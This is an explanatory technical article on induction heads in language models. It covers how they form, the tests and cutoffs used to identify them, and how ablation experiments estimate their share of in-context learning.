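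Repetition in the data also determines whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text based on the word statistics of real text. They varied how often a token repeated an earlier one and how often the repeat was followed by the same token as before. When one token in ten was a repeat, induction heads formed only if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. In models trained on ordinary text, they did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where more than 95% of sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens. Tom Lieberum, who commented on the original paper, had found that a context of four tokens was enough on artificial data. The limit therefore seems to depend on how useful copying is in the data. This is consistent with models learning induction because it lowers their loss, but it doesn't show how much the loss falls.

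Aoyama and colleagues also found that attention patterns change shortly before models get better at completing repeated random sequences, as one would expect if the heads cause the improvement. But they did not measure the in-context learning score. A further experiment could vary the batch size and check whether the score always rises when induction heads form. Even that would not show that the heads cause the rise, because Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier found that batch size also affects when attention heads start to follow grammatical structure, so several mechanisms could be changing at the same time.

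### After the phase change

The score stays nearly constant after the phase change in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, but the mechanisms behind it may change. The loss at position 50 keeps falling during training, which probably makes the same 0.4-nat improvement harder to achieve. Olsson and colleagues think models may need additional mechanisms to achieve it.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads during the training of three public models, each of which uses about a billion parameters per token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as it would by attending evenly to the whole text. In Pythia 1B, no head met this standard after 1.1 billion training tokens, but a separate check at 2.1 billion found one that reached 125 times. This fits the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens well. OLMo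 had induction heads by about 10 billion tokens and OLMoE by about 20 billion, which is the earliest OLMoE snapshot its developers published.

Xu then compared the first induction heads in each model with those at the end of training. Of the heads in either group, about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times to 3 and 1. In OLMo, no early heads dropped out, but new ones joined. The groups contain only a few heads, so a single head can change these fractions a lot. Induction heads as a whole could also keep the same share of the score while the individual heads change. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the heads identified during the phase change are the same ones that perform induction in the finished model.

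Kapl and colleagues found more continuity in their "grown" model, where 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had only four layers. Early rounds of layer copying disrupted prefix matching, but it recovered quickly with further training.

Kapl and colleagues found that function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by a prompt's examples, form after induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of these heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. A head could therefore contribute to the score by copying at first and in another way later, without visibly changing the score. Olsson and colleagues consider the claim that induction heads account for most of in-context learning better supported for the phase change than for the end of training.

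## Deciding which heads count as induction heads

Researchers need a list of induction heads before they can measure how much of in-context learning those heads account for. The measured share depends on how many heads the list includes and on what else those heads do. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must make the attended token more likely (copying). The definition leaves out the previous-token head and the rest of the circuit because tracing a circuit through the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers.

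### The two tests

The prefix-matching test has four steps.

1. Draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and the least common ones.
2. Write them out four times in a row, with a start-of-text token in front.
3. Run the model and record where the head attends from each repeated token.
4. Average the share of attention that goes to tokens that followed the current token in earlier copies.

If the random tokens include "lamp seven river", an induction head at a later "seven" should attend to an earlier "river". A perfect head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score about 0.03.

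The copying test measures which tokens the head makes more likely.

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens and take the head's output.
2. Convert that output directly into changes in the logits, as if no later layer processed it.
3. Subtract the average change and set negative values to zero, so that only increases count.
4. Calculate how much of the total increase, over all the tokens in the sample, goes to the token the head attends to.

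The result is rescaled to range from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token. Olsson and colleagues averaged each test over 10 random samples. In small models without MLP layers, both scores correlated well with measures computed from the weights. The researchers also report that they mistakenly left the start-of-text token out of the copying test, which made some heads' scores too low.

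Many later papers use only the prefix-matching test. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that this test is enough, because high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads while many less relevant heads also copy. They call the heads they select "behavioural" induction heads, since they have not checked the mechanism.

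The two tests can produce quite different lists, though. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes the top 5% on each, or about 51 heads. Only seven heads are in both groups, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Some of the other heads with high prefix-matching scores may still copy, but less strongly.

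In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token and then make it less likely. They are not induction heads under the two-part definition, but a list based on attention alone would include them. Removing them might improve the model's predictions of repeated text, which would make the measured share too low.

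### Longer random sequences

A common version of the prefix-matching test uses 50 random tokens repeated once. Each repeated token has exactly one correct position to attend to, the token after its first occurrence, which is 49 positions back. Yin and Steinhardt average the test over 1,000 sequences. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses the same design but adds a start-of-text token and uses 40 sequences. Crosbie and Shutova write out 50 tokens four times. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens repeated once, so the correct position is 999 positions back.

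The same score means different things in these versions. A score of 0.1 is about three times what a head would get by attending evenly to all tokens so far when 25 tokens are written four times, about seven times with 50 tokens written twice, and more than 140 times with 1,000 tokens written twice. The distance between repeats also matters, because some heads in the large models of Olsson and colleagues can only attend within a fixed window of recent tokens. Such a head could do well on the short test and score zero on the longest one.

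### Why the tokens are random

On ordinary text, other heads can look like induction heads. After "New", a simple copying head like those in one-layer models might attend to an earlier "York" even if that "York" followed "to". In a repeated random sequence, training statistics don't help a head find the next token, so a head that consistently finds it must be using the repetition.

The random-token test may miss heads that do induction on real text. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports several such heads in the model GPT-J. On prompts with worked examples, they attend to the examples' answers, much as an induction head would, but they don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

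Random sequences also exaggerate how often a model handles literal repetition. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), the classic induction pattern receives under 2% of attention on prose. The pattern could still have a large effect on the loss, since a little attention in the right place can change a prediction a lot. But high-scoring heads could also be doing much besides induction.

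### Where to draw the line

Scores on both tests form a continuum. Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of heads that scored far above chance, but the group was less distinct in large models than in small ones. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more on prefix matching, with some as high as 0.98. They removed the top 1% of heads and then the top 3%. The top 3% therefore includes both nearly perfect heads and heads with less than a third of their attention on prefix matching.

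Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of heads as induction heads, to separate them from the long tail of heads that do little or no induction. That is one of the 48 heads in the smallest model they studied, and 24 of the 1,200 in the largest version of GPT-2. A fixed percentage selects the same proportion of heads in every model, even if one model has many more induction heads than another. This is a problem for comparisons across model sizes, because the share of in-context learning attributed to induction heads could rise or fall with size just because the cutoff fits some models better.

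*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) lets the number of induction heads vary. It sorts the heads by score and finds the "elbow", the point where the curve of scores bends most sharply from high to low. It keeps the heads above the elbow, but always drops those that score below 0.1 and always keeps those above 0.3. Suppose 8 heads score above 0.3 and 40 score above 0.1. An elbow at rank 15 would select 15 heads, an elbow at rank 5 would select 8, and an elbow at rank 60 would select 40. This method adapts better to each model, but the limits of 0.1 and 0.3 are still judgement calls.

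Another option is to remove more and more heads and report the whole curve, which shows how much a result depends on the cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt remove from 1% to 20% of heads, and Kapl and colleagues remove up to 9%. Both also run versions that spare the top 2% of function-vector heads, some of which have high induction scores. At the highest percentages, however, many of the removed heads hardly do any induction, so the damage from removing them is weak evidence about induction.

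### Heads that translate and match patterns

A head can score high on both tests and still do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues searched their 13-billion-parameter model for heads that meet the definition and also do something more abstract, and they present three examples.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
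| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal-copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so a stricter cutoff would exclude it first. The translation head has a low copying score, and on the translated sentences it does not always directly make the right word more likely. The researchers guess that later layers have to process its output first. The copying test ignores later layers, so it may underrate heads like this one.

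To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines such as "April fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, where the model predicts the number, the head mostly attends to earlier lines of the same type. For "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" and largely ignores "grey bird", although "bird" is an exact match. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right positions. Because there are four types of line, attention spread evenly over all the earlier numbers would put only about a quarter there.

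These heads show that one head can do both literal and looser matching, but the researchers deliberately searched for such heads, so these examples can't tell us how common they are.

### How much of a head's effect is exact matching

The Redwood Research replication described earlier gives the most direct estimate of how much literal matching contributes. Exact matches preserved about 65% of an induction head's effect on the loss, and two-token matches preserved another 10%.

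Whether induction accounts for most of in-context learning could depend on these figures. If removing a model's induction heads cut its in-context learning score from 0.4 to 0.1 nats, the heads would account for 75% of the score. If exact matching produced 65% of that effect, it would account for 49% of the score. Including two-token matches would raise this to 56%. The calculation is only illustrative, because Redwood measured the effect on the loss in two-layer models, and the effect on the score could be split differently between types of matching.

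Redwood later tested the whole mechanism in more detail in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing everything that should be irrelevant under that explanation with values computed from a different text. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

The researchers picked out two induction heads by their attention patterns. Feeding both heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats. They then measured how much of this 0.053-nat increase each explanation avoided.

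| What the induction heads use, according to the explanation | Increase avoided |
|---|---|
| The textbook circuit: the current token for queries, the previous-token head for keys, and the attended token for values | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the fact that three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
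| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head, for example around quotation marks | 89% |

Each part of the textbook circuit did better when tested on its own. Restricting only the values to the attended token avoided 90% of the increase in loss, restricting only the keys avoided 79%, and restricting only the queries avoided 51%. The weakest part is therefore the assumption that a head searches using only the current token. The step to three tokens suggests that the heads respond more strongly when a longer stretch of text repeats.

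The 35% is consistent with the earlier 65%. The replication simplified only where the head attends, whereas causal scrubbing also restricted the information from which the model computes the queries, keys and values. A head can attend to roughly the right places while using more information than the textbook circuit allows.

The later results cover only predictions after certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help there. Including all tokens lowered the percentages. The researchers also think the two heads probably do some things besides induction. If a simple account is incomplete even for these heads and tokens, it is unlikely to cover everything induction heads do in a large model.

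For larger models, Crosbie and Shutova compared how few-shot accuracy changed when they removed whole heads and when they blocked only the heads' induction pattern, meaning their attention to tokens that followed similar ones. In Llama-3-8B, with 10 examples of a task that required recognizing repeated letters, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7% when they removed the top 1% of heads and to 65.3% when they blocked only the pattern. Blocking the pattern alone thus produced about four fifths of the drop. When the task was to sort pairs of words by category, removing the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 30.0 points and blocking their pattern lowered it by 17.2, so a larger share of the drop came from something else the heads do than in the first task. The same comparison could be made with per-token loss instead of few-shot accuracy.

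### Blending longer and shorter matches

Other work suggests that exact matching is one end of a range. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The models learn to predict the next token from how often each token has followed the current one across all its earlier occurrences.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, extend this to longer matches. In their sequences, the next token depends on the previous k tokens. They prove that a two-layer induction circuit can compare those k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens and weight what followed by the number of positions that agree. In the simplest case:

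weight = e^(β × number of matching positions)

β sets how strongly the head prefers better matches. Suppose k is 2 and the text contains one full match, 10 half matches and 100 stretches with no match. If β is 5, the full match gets about 93% of the weight, and the head works almost like a textbook induction head. If β is 2, the full match gets 24%, the half matches 32% and the stretches with no match 44%, so the head also raises the probability of tokens that are common in the text. That can be a good strategy when full matches are rare. The attention patterns of the trained transformers agreed with the theory.

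D'Angelo and colleagues did not test large language models, but *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* finds a similar preference in an existing one. Tokens that follow a two-token match receive more than twice as much attention as those that follow a one-token match, and those that follow a three-token match receive even more. When only a single token matches, the heads it examines still attend more to some earlier occurrences than others, depending on other content.

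If induction heads in large models also blend matches in this way, removing them would take away some general adaptation to a text's vocabulary along with the copying. Whether that adaptation is induction is partly a matter of definition, but it would count towards the heads' share of in-context learning either way, even on tokens that no earlier pair could have predicted.

### Heads that copy whole words

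Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found another group of heads that the random-token test mostly misses. These "concept-level" induction heads copy a whole word or name at once, even if it is several tokens long.

To find heads that carry a whole name, the researchers wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the random tokens. They took each head's output just before the name should recur and inserted it into a run of the model on text with a different first half, so there was nothing to copy. If this made the second token of the name more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole name and not just its next token. To find token-level heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

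In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two rankings had little overlap at the top. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. If a model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane" and is about to repeat the word, a token-level head attends to "window" and a concept-level head to "ane". The prefix-matching test only counts attention to the next token, so token-level heads score higher on it. There are exceptions, such as the third-strongest token-level head in Llama-2-7B, which also attends to the ends of words.

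The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model seems to conflict with this separation, because it scored 0.85 on random tokens. But Olsson and colleagues were looking for heads that did both kinds of copying, whereas Feucht and colleagues ranked every head on each kind. Heads that do both evidently exist but are probably a minority.

Removing token-level heads from Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. Removing concept-level heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. The model could still copy English words accurately after either removal, presumably because both kinds of head can copy them. With the top 32 token-level heads removed, about 3% of its heads, the model paraphrased sentences it had been asked to repeat. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models.

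This matters for the in-context learning score because much of the repetition in ordinary text consists of meaningful words and names. If concept-level heads can still copy these after the token-level heads are removed, the loss will rise less than if both were removed.

### Induction by heads below the cutoff

Estimating induction's share of in-context learning from a list of heads counts everything those heads do as induction and omits any induction done by other heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows how large the omission can be. Removing the five heads with the highest induction scores reduced in-context copying by 60.8% in the smallest GPT-2 model, but by only 4.7% in the next larger one. Five heads are a smaller fraction of the larger model's heads (1.3% compared with 3.5%), but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Other heads in the larger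 model must either do much of the copying already or take it over when the top five are removed.

Wang also grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect them. In the smallest GPT-2, the group that contained all five induction heads also contained other heads, and removing the whole group reduced copying by 94.7%. Some of these extra heads may do induction themselves, while others may only supply information that induction heads need. Adding them all to the list would capture any induction heads it had missed, but might also include heads that don't do induction.

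In their six-layer model without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues found one head that develops in the second half of training and is not an induction head by their tests. Removing it still has an effect similar to undoing the phase change, and they could not explain why.

Ranking heads by their behaviour on real text might catch some of the heads that tests on random tokens miss. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculate each head's average attention between every pair of token types, then measure how far the head's output in a particular text departs from what that average predicts. Known in-context learning heads rank near the top, but so do heads that track position or content. The method is therefore better suited to finding heads that use the context in some way than to deciding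 which of them do induction.

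## Removing heads and turning the damage into a share

Once researchers have a list of induction heads, they can remove those heads from a trained model, which is called ablation, and measure how much of the in-context learning score disappears. This is more direct evidence than the timing of the phase change, because the training and the texts stay the same and only the heads differ. Olsson and colleagues consider ablations by far their strongest evidence for the models they ablated. But different ways of removing a head can give different results.

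### What to put in the head's place

An attention head adds a vector at each position, so the simplest way to remove it is to add zeros instead, as Olsson and colleagues do. The drawback, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and needn't be neutral. If a head adds nearly the same vector at every position of every text, and later layers have adapted to it, zeroing the head might raise the loss a lot even if the head carries no information about the text.

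Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper about attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting the output into two parts:

head's output = average output + deviation from the average

Zeroing a head removes both its average output and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation seems better suited to studying in-context learning, since an average over many texts contains nothing specific to the text at hand. Yin and Steinhardt use it to avoid putting the model in a state that never occurred in training, and report that their findings hold under other ablation methods. The average has to come from texts that suit the measurement. Kapl and colleagues average over ordinary text when they measure per-token loss and over prompts with worked examples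 when they measure few-shot performance.

Mean ablation can also be too weak an intervention to be informative. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore relies on zeroing, but treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the heads, not as a precise measure of what they do.

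Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. This output is realistic, but an induction head would then promote a name from the wrong text, which could do more harm than having no head. Optimal ablation uses the constant vector that gives the lowest loss, to minimize the damage caused by a poor choice of replacement.

Where the zeros go in the computation also matters. A layer places the outputs of its heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing one head's slice before the mixing removes that head, while zeroing a slice of the same size afterwards removes a bit of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in existing code and compared the two on the smallest GPT-2 model, using a task that required repeating a sequence of four words. The effects of the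 144 heads under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Full removal and the two-pass method

Removing a head also changes what later layers receive. In the text about Mira Okafor, if researchers zero the previous-token head and let the rest of the model run as usual, the induction head can no longer find its match. The loss on the second "Okafor" then rises about as much as if they had removed the induction head itself. Olsson and colleagues call this method a full ablation.

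Their main results use a different method, pattern-preserving ablation, which runs the model twice on each text.

1. In the first run, the model is intact. The researchers save the attention pattern of every head and discard the predictions.
2. In the second run, they replace the chosen head's output with zeros and force every head to use its saved attention pattern.

Later heads therefore attend to the same positions as before, and the removal can only affect what they copy from there. If the researchers remove the previous-token head this way, the induction head still attends to "Okafor" and copies it, so the loss on that token hardly changes. Removing the induction head itself stops the copying.

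A full ablation measures how well the model does without the head, including the effect on later heads that depended on it. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves out the head's effect on where later heads attend. This avoids counting an induction head's copying as part of a previous-token head's contribution. But it could also understate an induction head's contribution if later heads use its output to find the right position.

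### From two losses to a share

The share of in-context learning that a set of heads accounts for is the fraction of the score that disappears without them:

share = 1 − (score after removal ÷ score of the intact model)

The losses in this table are invented.

| Model | Loss at position 50 | Loss at position 500 | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 | |
| Without the induction heads | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.10 | 75% |
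| Without one other head | 3.60 | 3.05 | 0.55 | −37.5% |

Without its induction heads, this model predicts token 500 only slightly better than token 50, and three quarters of the score is gone. The other head has a negative share, although removing it made the model worse at both positions. The reason is easier to see with the formula written another way:

share = (rise in loss at position 500 − rise in loss at position 50) ÷ score of the intact model

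The induction heads' share is (0.35 − 0.05) ÷ 0.40, or 75%. The other head's share is (0.25 − 0.40) ÷ 0.40, or −37.5%. The share depends on the difference in damage between the end and the start of a text, so a head that matters more at the start gets a negative share, however useful it is.

In real models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing a head raises the in-context learning score for most heads that are not induction heads. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from what it learned in training or from the context. For example, a head might help the model complete "Eiffel" with "Tower". Removing it raises the loss the first time the phrase appears. By position 500 the phrase may have appeared already, and the induction heads can copy it. The loss then rises less late in the context than early, so the score goes up.

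Damage that is equal at both positions gives a share of zero, however large the damage is. Kapl and colleagues found something close to this when they removed 9% of the heads in models of about three billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions after the first few tokens, so comparing shares alone would make these heads look almost useless. Removing induction heads caused damage that kept growing with position.

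Researchers who report a share should therefore also report the loss at each position, before and after the removal.

### Comparing with random heads

A share also needs a comparison with random heads, because removing almost any part of a model changes its score. If removing the induction heads gave a share of 75% and removing the same number of random heads gave 20%, only the 55-point difference would suggest that induction heads are special.

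Kapl and colleagues compare their results on the score with those for 16 random sets of heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also matches the random heads by layer. It zeroes the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer, then the same number of random heads in each layer, and reports both changes as percentages of the intact model's performance on a set of in-context tasks. Matching by layer makes the comparison fairer because induction heads tend to cluster in particular layers, and removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing them from others, whatever their function.

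Huang ran a more thorough experiment. After correcting the code, Huang used half of the examples to choose the five heads whose removal did the most damage and the other half to measure that damage. Removing one of the five raised the loss on the right answer by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 nats for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind raised the loss as much as the chosen five.

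Yet three of those five heads are in the first layer, where induction heads cannot form. They might supply information that induction heads need, or they might be important for almost any task. Huang tested the second possibility by removing the same heads while the model did arithmetic. Removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but removing random heads often produced a difference that large, and the difference for the chosen heads shrank when Huang repeated the test with more examples. A comparison with random heads can establish that the chosen heads matter, but tests on repeated random tokens are still necessary to establish that they matter because they do induction.

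The experiment also illustrates how measuring loss can detect damage that accuracy misses. The intact model ranked the right answer first 99.5% of the time, but its average loss on that answer was 0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. A further 0.41 nats would lower the probability to about 0.29, but accuracy would not change if the right answer remained the most likely.

### Small models without MLP layers

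Olsson and colleagues removed each head in turn from their small models, which have 12 heads per layer. They repeated this at many points during training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations, and measured the losses on 10,000 texts each time. They concluded that induction heads account for almost all of the in-context learning in the models without MLP layers, from the beginning of the phase change until the end of training.

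The result is convincing partly because these models are so simple that little else in them can interfere with the measurement. The logits are the sum of a term that depends only on the current token and terms that come from the attention heads. The first term is the same whatever came before, so it can't contribute to in-context learning, and all of the score must come from the heads. With fixed attention patterns, each head is also linear, so removing a head has the same effect as subtracting every term in which it appears, apart from a rescaling step just before the logits.

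"Almost all" is not a measured percentage, because Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and never removed all the induction heads together. The effects of single removals don't have to add up to the effect of removing the group, even if the heads' contributions to the logits do, because the loss is not proportional to the logits.

Suppose two induction heads each raise the logit of "Okafor" by 3, and "Okafor" would have a probability of 0.02 with both heads removed. These figures are also invented.

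| Induction heads present | Probability of "Okafor" | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| One | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 3.91 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by 1.12 nats, which adds up to 2.24 for the two heads. Removing both together raises it by 3.80, so adding the single removals would miss about 40% of the effect. In this example the error understates the induction heads' importance, so it does not weaken the conclusion that they produce most of the score. However, a plot of single-head removals cannot give their exact share.

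### Does removing an induction head undo the phase change?

The score depends only on the average losses at two positions. Olsson and colleagues also checked whether removing a head affects the same individual tokens as the phase change did.

They took the 10,000 token losses from the snapshot at the end of the phase change and subtracted those from the snapshot at the start. The differences are negative for tokens that the model learned to predict better. They scaled this list of differences as a vector to length 1 and called it the before-and-after vector. Then they removed a head and listed how much the loss on each of the same tokens changed. Finally, they took the dot product of the two lists, which multiplies them token by token and adds up the results. It is positive if removing the head moves the losses in the same overall direction as the phase change did, and negative if it moves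 them in the opposite direction.

Suppose that during the phase change, the loss on a repeated "Okafor" falls by 3 nats, the loss on "locked" rises by 1 nat in a sentence where the model now wrongly expects "Okafor", and the loss on an ordinary "the" stays the same.

| Token | Change in the phase change | Scaled to length 1 | Change when the head is removed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okafor" | −3.0 | −0.95 | +2.0 | −1.90 |
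| "locked" | +1.0 | +0.32 | −0.6 | −0.19 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product is −2.09. It would be −3.16 if removing the heads completely reversed the phase change, and 0 if it affected only "the".

For real induction heads, the dot product is negative, so removing one is partly like undoing the phase change. If other abilities that formed in the same period had caused the change in token losses, we would not expect removing an induction head to reverse it.

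Even with this measure, a removal that raises the loss on every token can have a negative dot product, because the phase change lowered the average loss. In the example, raising all three losses by 1 nat would give −0.63. Dividing by the length of the second list as well would measure how similar the two patterns are regardless of the amount of damage, which would make general damage easier to recognise.

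### Why MLP layers make the result less certain

The small models with MLP layers gave broadly similar results. Olsson and colleagues consider it settled that induction heads increase in-context learning in these models too, but they call the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism only suggestive. They also found two exceptions they could not explain. In the four-layer model with MLP layers, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. In the six-layer one, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

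The main difficulty is that an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to whatever the heads have added. The effect of removing a head then depends on which other heads are present, and the contributions no longer nearly add up. Olsson and colleagues describe two ways in which this could mislead:

- A head might do nothing useful for in-context learning, but its output might keep the inputs of some neurons in their normal range. Zeroing the head would then disrupt those neurons and make the head look important.
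- An MLP layer might use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one. Removing one would then do little damage, and both heads would look unimportant.

In an extreme version of the second case, each head has a share of zero when removed alone, while the pair has a share of 50%. When two heads work in sequence, their separate shares can instead add up to more than the pair's share. In a full ablation, removing either the previous-token head or the induction head could destroy the same 50% of the score, so adding the two shares would count it twice.

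Other parts of a model can also compensate when a component is removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that removing one attention layer can cause another to partly make up for it. They studied factual recall, not in-context learning, but the same effect could make an induction head look less important than it normally is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial compensation for many single heads in Pythia-1B, including some in the last layer. No later layer can take over from those, so the final rescaling before the logits is a likely cause. Olsson and colleagues had warned that this rescaling might mask the importance of individual heads when several do similar work. Models without MLP layers also have this step, so they are not completely free of the problem.

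Removing all the induction heads together avoids part of this difficulty, since none remain to compensate for the loss of the others. It also takes the model further from its normal state, so the choice between zeroing the heads' outputs and replacing them with their averages matters more.

Group removals have not clearly confirmed the result for small models with MLP layers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from models with fewer than 160 million parameters, the score changed no more than when they removed random heads, though induction heads did matter in larger models. This counts against the idea that induction heads always produce most of the score in small models. The two experiments used different methods, though. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of removed heads with averages instead of zeros, and they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models this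 small, the top 2% of either type is only one to three heads, so sparing a single head that did both jobs could make a large difference. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same small models to show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their larger models because of the computation required. Each removal takes computation in proportion to the number of parameters, and larger models also have more heads to remove. They estimate that a model with 1,000 times as many parameters has about ten times as many heads, so removing each one in turn takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

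### Removing a head or an MLP layer in eight small models

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared the two kinds of component directly in eight open models with 70 million to about 410 million parameters. In each model, the study zeroed the head with the highest induction score and, separately, the whole MLP layer at the same depth, then measured the effect on a synthetic task of completing copied sequences. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the intact model's copying score. The last column compares the induction head's effect with the effects of 24 random heads.

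| Model | Lost without the top induction head | Lost without the MLP layer | Standard deviations above random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.8% | 2.0% | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.4% | 1.0% | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 3.8% | 1.2% | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.4% | 18.9% | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.3% | 3.7% | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8% | −2.2% | 2.1 |

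Removing the MLP layer did more damage than removing the induction head in five of the eight models. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes only that induction heads contribute causally to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than MLP layers. Removing the induction head did more damage in the other three models, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which are also the only models where it was clearly more damaging than removing random heads.

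Pythia-70M shows why the comparison with random heads is necessary. Removing its top induction head lowered the copying score by 12.4%, the largest drop from removing a head in any of the models, but this was less than one standard deviation above the average drop for random heads. In a model with only 48 heads, removing almost any of them may do serious damage. In Pythia-410M, a drop of 0.8% was about two standard deviations above the average for random heads.

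The small losses are surprising, because copying is what induction heads do and all eight heads had induction scores of at least 0.87. The most likely explanation is that other heads can do the same copying. If so, we can learn little about induction heads as a group by removing only the top one.

The results for MLP layers are also hard to interpret. An MLP layer can't find and copy an earlier token by itself, but it may process what the heads have copied or prepare information for later heads to match. It is also much larger than a single head, so removing it may simply damage predictions in general, and the study did not compare it with other MLP layers.

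Saldaña Ulloa measured copying in artificial sequences, where almost every correct answer is available from the context, so these percentages are not shares of the in-context learning score. In ordinary text, only some tokens repeat an earlier pattern. A head that is essential for copying those tokens could still account for a small part of the improvement in loss between positions 50 and 500.

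## Separating tokens that could have been copied from the rest

Removing heads gives a poor estimate of induction's share of in-context learning when other heads can take over the copying. Researchers can instead sort tokens by whether they could have been copied from earlier in the text, then compare losses in the two groups, since exact copying can only help where a text repeats itself. This method requires no ablation or list of induction heads, but its results are easy to misread.

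### The repeated-pair rule

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call a token induction-predictable if it and the token before it repeat a pair that occurred earlier in the same text. In symbols, the token at position j is induction-predictable if, for some earlier position i:

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

In the text "Mira Okafor unlocked the gate. At noon Mira Okafor locked it", the second "Okafor" is induction-predictable because "Mira Okafor" has occurred before. The second "Mira" is not induction-predictable, even though the word has occurred before, because it follows "noon", which has no earlier occurrence for an induction head to match.

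By this rule, 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens (31.7%) in the researchers' training data were induction-predictable. The data came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The models processed up to 2,048 tokens at a time.

The rule matches only identical tokens, so "National" with a space in front does not match "National" without one, although a model represents them with very similar vectors. Şahin and colleagues therefore also tried a looser rule, in which two tokens match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.3. That raised the fraction to 52.5%.

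### The score on tokens that could not be copied

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary 1-billion-parameter transformer. They tracked its in-context learning score both on all texts and on only the texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token was induction-predictable.

On all texts together, the score jumped early in training, as it does in the phase change. In two additional runs of the same model, it peaked at 0.45 nats after about 3.4 billion tokens and then settled at 0.42, close to the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues had found. On the texts without induction-predictable tokens at the two positions, the score did not jump suddenly.

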